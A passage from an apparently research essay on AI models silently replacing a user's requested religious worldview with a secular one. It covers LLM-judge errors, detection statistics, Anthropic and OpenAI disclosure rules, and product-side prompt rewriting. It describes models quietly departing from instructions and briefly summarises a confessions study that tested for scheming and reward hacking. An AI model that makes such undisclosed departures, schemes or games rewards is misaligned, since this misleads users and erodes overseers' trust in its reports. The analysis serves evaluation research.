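Adding a second judge helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two thirds of their errors. If two judges each misjudged about a tenth of the answers independently, they would share only about a tenth of their errors. Judges from different companies may share fewer errors, but they could still both default to a secular worldview.

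Experts can at least help choose the automated judge. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a reviewer with master's-level training in Islamic studies compared five candidate judges on 20 answers about Islamic scholarship. DeepSeek-Chat was too lenient on incomplete answers and less sensitive to distinctions between scholarly disciplines. GPT-5.2 reasoned well but tolerated some mismatch with the source texts, so the researchers paired it with the stricter Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had agreed most closely with the expert, to settle large disagreements between the two. The sample was small, but it revealed differences between the judges that matter for detecting substitution.

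### Gloo's judges in December and June

A judge can also change between two rounds of the same test. Gloo used the same two judge models for its Christian benchmark in December 2025 and June 2026. For each area of life, a judge scores answers to questions from other areas only if it first classifies them as relevant to that area.

The faith judge considered 24% of GPT OSS 120B's answers from other areas relevant in December and 39% in June. For the meaning judge, the figure rose from 59% to 76%. Gloo says it is "unsure why this occurred" and notes that it can't control how the judge models change.

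The judges found more of GPT OSS 120B's answers relevant, which gave it more chances to earn points, and its overall Christian score rose from 68 to 70. GPT-5.1's score fell from 68 to 64 because the additional answers had lower scores and the judges applied the rubric more strictly to some questions about faith. The overall scores of two Claude models didn't change, even though the judges also found more of their answers relevant, so a stable overall score is weak evidence that a judge is scoring consistently.

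The judges may not be the whole explanation. GPT OSS 120B's more religious language in June, described earlier, would make more of its answers relevant to faith. In the Christian test, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions about character fell from 87% to 38%. A stricter reading of the rubric can't explain that drop, because those questions have an answer key.

Having the June judges mark the December answers again would have separated these causes, because any change in the scores would have come from the judges. Without this check, a developer could report that a new model follows religious requests better when only the marking has changed.

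Human ratings could have provided a fixed comparison for the judges' scores, but Skytland and colleagues had human experts review the questions, not the scores, and left validation by theologians and pastors to future work. They report that the two judge models ranked the tested models similarly, but they give no agreement figures.

### How missed answers lower the measured rate

Poor detection can distort the measured substitution rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are silent substitutions, and that reviewers catch 20% of these and wrongly flag 2% of the other 900. They would flag 38 answers in total, giving a measured rate of 3.8% when the true rate is 10%.

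| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted answers | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Other answers | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

The reviewers report 38 cases, or 3.8%, when the true rate is 10%. Almost half of those reports are mistakes, so a developer who checked them might reasonably conclude that the problem is even rarer.

Poor detection also makes differences between models look smaller. If a second model substituted 20% of the time, the same reviewers would flag 40 real cases and 16 false ones, for a reported rate of 5.6%. That is less than one and a half times the first model's reported rate, even though the second model substitutes twice as often.

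Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of these reviewers. They judge 902 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but someone who approved every answer would judge 900 correctly. Their κ against the truth is only about 0.25. Similarly, in *JuICE*, Claude Opus 4.7 classified 85% of sentences correctly but found only 24% of those with errors.

If researchers know how well their reviewers perform, they can correct the reported rate:

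true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

If reviewers flag 3.8% of answers, catch 20% of substitutions and wrongly flag 2% of faithful answers, the estimated true rate of substitution is (3.8% − 2%) ÷ (20% − 2%) = 10%. Small mistakes change this estimate a lot. If researchers thought the false-flag rate was 3%, they would calculate a true rate of about 4.7%. Improving detection is therefore much more useful than refining the correction. A second reviewer with unrelated blind spots would raise the catch rate from 20% to 36%, but one with the same blind spots would add nothing.

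### Better ways to review

Some improvements to the review don't require knowledge of Jainism. The reviewer should see the original request beside the answer, along with the model's answer to the same request without the words about Jainism. He could then check, as described earlier, whether the two answers are interchangeable and whether the comfort survives without the Jain vocabulary. He should do this for many answers, since Suchdev and Lovato found that some failures of cultural adaptation are visible only across a whole collection.

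A checklist could supply the knowledge he lacks. A constructed version for Jain funeral reflections might look like this, although Jain readers should write the real one:

| Question | Faithful answer | Sign of substitution |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened to Asha? | Her soul has gone on to another life | She survives in people's memories |
| What do her deeds affect? | Her own next life, as well as other people | Only the people she helped |
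| Why can the mourners take comfort? | The soul is indestructible | They will heal with time |

Researchers have begun to build tests with this kind of guidance. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) contains 555 moral dilemmas for seven religious traditions and a secular comparison. Its LLM judges receive instructions for each dilemma and relevant passages from the tradition's texts. In one dilemma, a Catholic must decide whether to consent to an assisted death for a dying father. An answer that helps bring about the death receives the lowest score "regardless of eloquence", which addresses the problem of fluency. An answer that only says the Church forbids it and recommends a priest can't score well either, because it gives the user no real help.

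The dilemmas also continue for a second turn, in which the user pushes back. Kadous and colleagues found that one line naming the user's faith was usually enough for a first answer faithful to it, but models often abandoned that answer in the second turn. A reviewer who reads only the first answer would miss this change. In the Catholic example, however, the user asks the model to set the faith aside, so a secular reply follows the new request and is not a silent substitution.

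The design has weaknesses. A language model drafted the material under human direction, and qualified reviewers have so far audited three of the eight sets. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the two judges, was also one of the five models tested.

In *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) treats substitution between denominations as a distinct error, with "Giving Baptist counsel for a Catholic question" as an example. Each of the 120 scenarios lists what a good answer should do and what it must not do. For Catholic questions, the rubric penalises an answer that presents defined dogma as private opinion. Chao uses three LLM judges and requires a comparison with qualified human reviewers before any strong claims about which model is best.

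For Islamic rulings, the rubric in *SAHM* (2026) covers the justification and conditions as well as the ruling, and a one-word ruling scores very low. This is useful because a model could keep the ruling but replace the reasons. However, the judge compares each answer with a single reference, so a faithful answer from another school of law could lose marks.

A checklist also needs the right examples. *JuICE* reports that giving a judge definitions and examples of each type of error raised the share of errors it found from 34% to 39%, but more of its flags were wrong. When the examples covered only language mistakes and factual errors, the judge became worse at finding four of the five deeper types. A checklist of Jain names and dates could therefore make a judge less likely to detect a missing worldview.

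Difficult cases still need experts. According to *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), the International Islamic Fiqh Academy holds that qualified scholars must vet AI answers on religious matters. Vetting every private conversation would be impractical, but vetting a test sample is feasible. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) proposes using three to five Islamic scholars from different schools and regions for each prompt and recording where they disagree. A similar panel for Asha's reflection might include Shvetambara and Digambara Jains, with lay people as well as scholars.

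To measure how often reviewers miss substitutions, researchers could write pairs of reflections, one faithful and one substituted, with the same length, polish and Jain vocabulary. Jain readers would confirm which were faithful, and new reviewers would then judge them in random order. Some reviewers would see only the answer, some would also see the request, and others would also see the request and the checklist. Comparing Jains, members of other religions and LLM judges in each condition would show who misses the change and how much the request and the checklist help.

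## Whether models and products disclose a departure

A substitution that reviewers miss would do much less harm if the model disclosed it to the user. In the reflection for Asha, one sentence would be enough, such as "I have left out the Jain teaching on rebirth". Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that call for such disclosure, but the rules work better for deliberate changes than for changes the model doesn't detect.

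### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes close to describing silent substitution. Claude may decline all or part of a task and doesn't always have to explain why, but it should be open about declining. Anthropic considers it a form of dishonesty to deliver a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. It also wants Claude to be able to argue for a position in terms its holders would recognise. By these standards, Claude should either write the Jain reflection as a Jain might or tell Asha's granddaughter that it hasn't.

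OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition on October 29, 2026, which has five core values. One is faithfulness to human intent. Another is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The five lines for Asha fall short on both values.

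An earlier edition (OpenAI, 2025) has detailed rules that can be applied to the funeral request. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with its predecessor and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The older rules are therefore probably still a fair guide, though individual sentences may have changed.

| Rule in the October 2025 edition | Applied to the funeral request |
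|---|---|
| If the model can't fulfil an instruction, it should be explicit about this and follow the rest | If it can't write from Jain teaching, it should tell her and then supply what it can |
| It should generally fulfil requests for perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion | A wish for balance is no reason to make the reflection less Jain |
| It should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding | It may not drop rebirth on purpose and keep quiet about it |
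| It should be forthright about actions that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential | It should mention that rebirth is missing, whatever the reason |
| If it is unsure of an inessential detail, it should leave the detail out | This is no excuse here, because she asked for rebirth by name |

Under the last rule, a model could still leave out most of the requested worldview without stating anything false about it. For example, a model that is unsure what Jains believe about the next life could treat the belief as a detail and avoid mentioning it.

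In one of OpenAI's examples, a user requests an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer argues that parts of his leadership could be seen as effective, and adds that this doesn't make him morally good. This thesis is weaker than the one requested, much like the one in the libertarian's essay on the minimum wage, but the answer's first sentence discloses the change.

The rules are equally strict about disclosing small changes to code. When a user in a chat asks for type annotations in a short program, the model tells the user in the approved answer that it changed a 0 to 0.0. Replacing rebirth with remembrance is a much larger change, and a user is less likely to notice it without being told.

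OpenAI also ranks answers to factual questions from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Silent substitution would rank last. The ranking is less convincing where it would put a refusal above a departure the model discloses. Asha's granddaughter might well prefer a clearly labelled general reflection to nothing, since she could add the Jain teaching herself.

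### When the model doesn't register its own swap

Rules against deception usually depend on intent. OpenAI's definition of a lie of omission includes the word "deliberately", and Anthropic's constitution prohibits false impressions that Claude creates intentionally. So whether the funeral reflection breaks such a rule depends on how the model came to write it.

If the model's written reasoning includes the line "Some guests won't be Jain, so keep this universal," the model has identified the change, and leaving it out of the answer looks like deliberate withholding. OpenAI hides this reasoning from users, except perhaps in summary, so a plan recorded there doesn't count as telling them. If the reasoning instead includes "Use Jain ideas of karma and rebirth" and the model then writes the constructed line about Asha being reborn in stories, nothing in the process marks the text as a departure,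 and it would be hard to call the answer a lie.

The second answer still breaks the rule about following instructions, but a duty to disclose unmet instructions helps little when nothing has detected the failure. The user sees no difference between the two cases. A rule about the answer itself would cover both. When a user requests a worldview, the answer should state which beliefs its reasoning relies on. A reviewer could check this without knowing whether the substitution was deliberate.

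Such a rule would also fill a gap, since Wingate and colleagues found hardly any mention of religion in either company's rules. They argue that developers should handle religion explicitly, with policies they can defend. They are concerned with cases where nobody requested religion, but a policy for explicit requests would be easier to agree on.

A company that builds a product on a model can give the model instructions that users don't see. A funeral home's chatbot, for example, might run on an OpenAI model instructed to keep every text non-denominational. Under the 2025 rules, the company's instruction outranks the user's. In a similar example from OpenAI, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that the user may not know about the instruction. The funeral home's chatbot could still say that it writes only non-religious texts, which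 would protect the user and reveal very little about the company's instructions.

Published rules are also goals that models may not meet. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition of its rules that its models did not yet fully follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used LLM judges to score the answers. GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but a judge with the blind spots described in the previous section could give a good score to an essay with a softened thesis.

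### Training models to confess

The most relevant experiment on disclosure is in OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, December 2025). After GPT-5 Thinking answered a prompt, the researchers asked it for a "confession", a separate account of how well the answer followed the model's instructions and policies. In training, they rewarded the confession only for its honesty, and this did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model was not penalized for admitting a failure.

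The researchers tested the model for invented facts, unmet instructions, scheming (secretly pursuing a different goal) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). On average, it both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest, which means that much of its willingness to admit failures was present before training.

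The 4.4% combines two different rates:

unconfessed failures = failure rate × (1 − confession rate)

A model would score 4.4% if it failed 10% of the time and confessed to 56% of its failures, or if it failed 40% of the time and confessed to 89% of them. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that the confessions are reliable. The substitution rate combines two rates in much the same way.

None of the four kinds of failure was a change of worldview. Unmet instructions come closest, but a model can check whether it kept to a word limit or avoided a forbidden phrase. To disclose the substitution in the funeral reflection, it would have to recognise that "she is reborn whenever we tell her stories" isn't what Jains mean by rebirth. It would be acting as an LLM judge of its own work, with the same defaults that produced the text.

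The best judges in *JuICE* noticed missing cultural context 19% to 31% of the time. If a model did no better, and 25 of its 100 answers were substitutions, it would report 5 to 8 of them. It would wrongly report no substitution in the other 17 to 20, which is worse than no confession at all if the user trusts the report. The comparison is rough because nobody had trained those judges to confess.

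It might work better for a product to ask the model a specific question, such as "According to this text, why can the mourners take comfort?", than to ask whether the answer followed the instructions. An accurate reply would be that Asha lives on in their stories. A reader with the checklist for Jain reflections could see that this doesn't match, even if the model didn't recognise it as a mistake.

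To test this, researchers could have Jain readers sort a set of answers into faithful and substituted ones. They would then record whether the model reported a substitution unprompted, when asked for a general confession, and when asked specifically about substitution. The set needs faithful answers to reveal false confessions, since a model that confessed every time would report every real substitution. In the confession study, the model confessed only on request, after its main answer, so a user in an ordinary chat would see no confession unless the product requested and displayed one.

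### When the product rewrites the request

Sometimes a product changes a request before it reaches the model that produces the output. Commercial image generators often use a language model to expand or translate a user's prompt, then generate the image from the new version. Users typically can't turn this off. Developers can see the revised prompt through the programming interface, but website users usually can't.

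*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, an audit from September 2026, examined this step in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. The researchers wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", on 14 subjects from housing to religion. They submitted each one in English without naming a country, and again for 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian, for a total of 8,960 prompts per system.

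To measure how much naming a place changed the revised prompt, they used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers:

markedness = 1 − similarity (revised prompt without a place, revised prompt with a place)

A score of 0 would mean that naming the place made no difference. Scores for the US were the lowest, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the UK at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were also high. The default was therefore closest to an American scene. A high score can be appropriate, since a living room in Finland should differ from one with no location. Some of GPT-Image's scores may also reflect machine translation, because it returned about half of its revised prompts in languages other than English. The other two systems always returned English, and their scores followed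 broadly the same order.

A second score measured flattening by checking whether the same few words turned up regardless of subject. It was highest for Swiss and Nordic settings, so flattening wasn't limited to non-Western cultures. At least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared there in 77% to 96% of prompts. For Finland, "snow" and "birch" appeared even in prompts about politics or advertising. Pyramids and a sphinx appeared for Egypt, and sombreros and cacti for Mexico.

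These stereotypes might have appeared in the pictures anyway, so the researchers gave both the original and the revised prompts from GPT-Image to two other image models, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, which don't revise prompts. They kept all other settings the same and had another model describe the pictures in words. The revised prompts produced more stereotyped images:

| Place | Distinctive only with the revised prompts | Distinctive with the original prompts too |
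|---|---|---|
| Australia | Outback, kangaroo | |
| UK | Cobblestones, pub | |
| India | Marigolds, the Taj Mahal | Bindi, dhoti, curry |

Revising the prompts raised the flattening score from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 on Flux. Only the prompt changed, so this is good evidence that revision causes flattening. The evidence covers one revision system and four English-speaking settings, including the US, and a smaller test on Switzerland had similar results. Revision isn't the only cause, since across the three commercial systems, only 33% to 46% of the distinctive features in the pictures were already distinctive in the revised prompts.

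Someone who asked for a living room in Finland got an exaggerated and very narrow version of Finnishness, which is the opposite of substituting an American room. The audit is useful here because it shows a product altering the cultural content of a request without telling the user, while the image model accurately follows the altered version.

A text product could do the same with the opposite effect. Suppose it rewrote the granddaughter's request as "a warm, inclusive funeral reflection with some Jain references" before passing it to the writing model. The model could follow that instruction fully and have no departure to disclose. Only the product has both versions of the request, so the product would have to disclose the change, most simply by displaying the rewritten request.

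Companies can also remove that record. The researchers had planned to include xAI's image system but had to drop it after xAI withdrew access to revised prompts, so an outsider auditing the system now would have only the images.

### Forms of notice and their costs

A model could inform the user in several ways. These are constructed examples for Asha's funeral:

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
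|---|---|---|
| One-line notice | "I kept this general and left out Jain teaching on rebirth." | The model has to register the change |
| Clarifying question | "Should this follow Digambara or Shvetambara practice?" | The answer doesn't guarantee a faithful text |
| Statement of tradition | "This follows Jain teaching: the comfort is that her soul has gone on to another life." | It can be wrong, and then it misleads |

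OpenAI's 2025 rules include an example of a one-line notice. For a poem in which every line must have exactly 9 or 13 syllables, the approved answer adds that the user "may want to double check". This works for syllables because anyone can count them. "You may want to check this with a Jain" would be less helpful, because it could accompany any answer, faithful or not, and doesn't identify what might be missing, as a good notice should.

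Clarifying questions are best when the request leaves a choice open. In OpenAI's examples, the model should ask before writing a Valentine's card, but should guess which Rochester a user means and state the guess. Asha's granddaughter had already specified Jain teaching on karma and rebirth. Asking whether she wanted a religious text would make her repeat herself, and if she said yes, the model could still write about memory and healing instead. The question about Digambara or Shvetambara practice is more useful, though she may not know the answer.

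The statement of tradition is the most promising of the three because it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own mistake. It resembles the closing line that The Gospel Coalition proposed, but a label such as "written from a Jain perspective" isn't enough. That label would be false if it were attached to the five lines, and it would make the granddaughter less likely to look for a problem. A statement that gives the reason for comfort is safer, because if it mentions the soul's next life and the reflection doesn't, anyone can see the mismatch.

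Notices also become clutter if they are too common. Suppose a model gives notice in 60% of the answers where it has departed from the request and wrongly does so in 5% of the faithful ones. How useful the notices are depends heavily on how often it departs:

| In 1,000 answers | 200 departures | 20 departures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct notices | 120 | 12 |
| False notices | 40 | 49 |
| Share of notices that are false | 25% | 80% |
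| Departures without a notice | 80 | 8 |
| Share of answers without a notice that are departures | 9.5% | 0.9% |

With 200 departures, most notices are correct, but a user who assumes that no notice means no departure will be wrong about one time in ten. With 20, that assumption is fairly safe, but four out of five notices are false, and users will learn to skip them. A model that departs less often therefore needs a lower false-notice rate to keep its notices worth reading.

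OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 that reduced unnecessary caveats, and another that cut phrases such as "If you want…". Users probably welcomed both changes, but "If you want, I can add the Jain teaching on rebirth" is also a natural way to tell someone that the teaching is missing. In August, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec, so it evidently wants its models to keep making some disclosures.

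Preference training could discourage these notices. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered people's ratings more than factual errors did, and raters might treat "I left out the Jain teaching" as a partial refusal. The same reflection would then score higher without the notice, so training would favour leaving it out. To avoid this, a developer could rate the notice separately from the text and reward it only for accuracy, as OpenAI's researchers did with confessions.

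The notice should also stay outside the reflection, so that nobody reads it aloud at the funeral. This is harder when a product requests only the finished text and inserts it into a printed programme. OpenAI's rules discourage extra commentary in such cases, but one approved answer states an assumption in a code comment, where it doesn't affect how the code runs. A funeral product could similarly ask for the text and the notice in separate fields and show the notice to whoever approves the programme.
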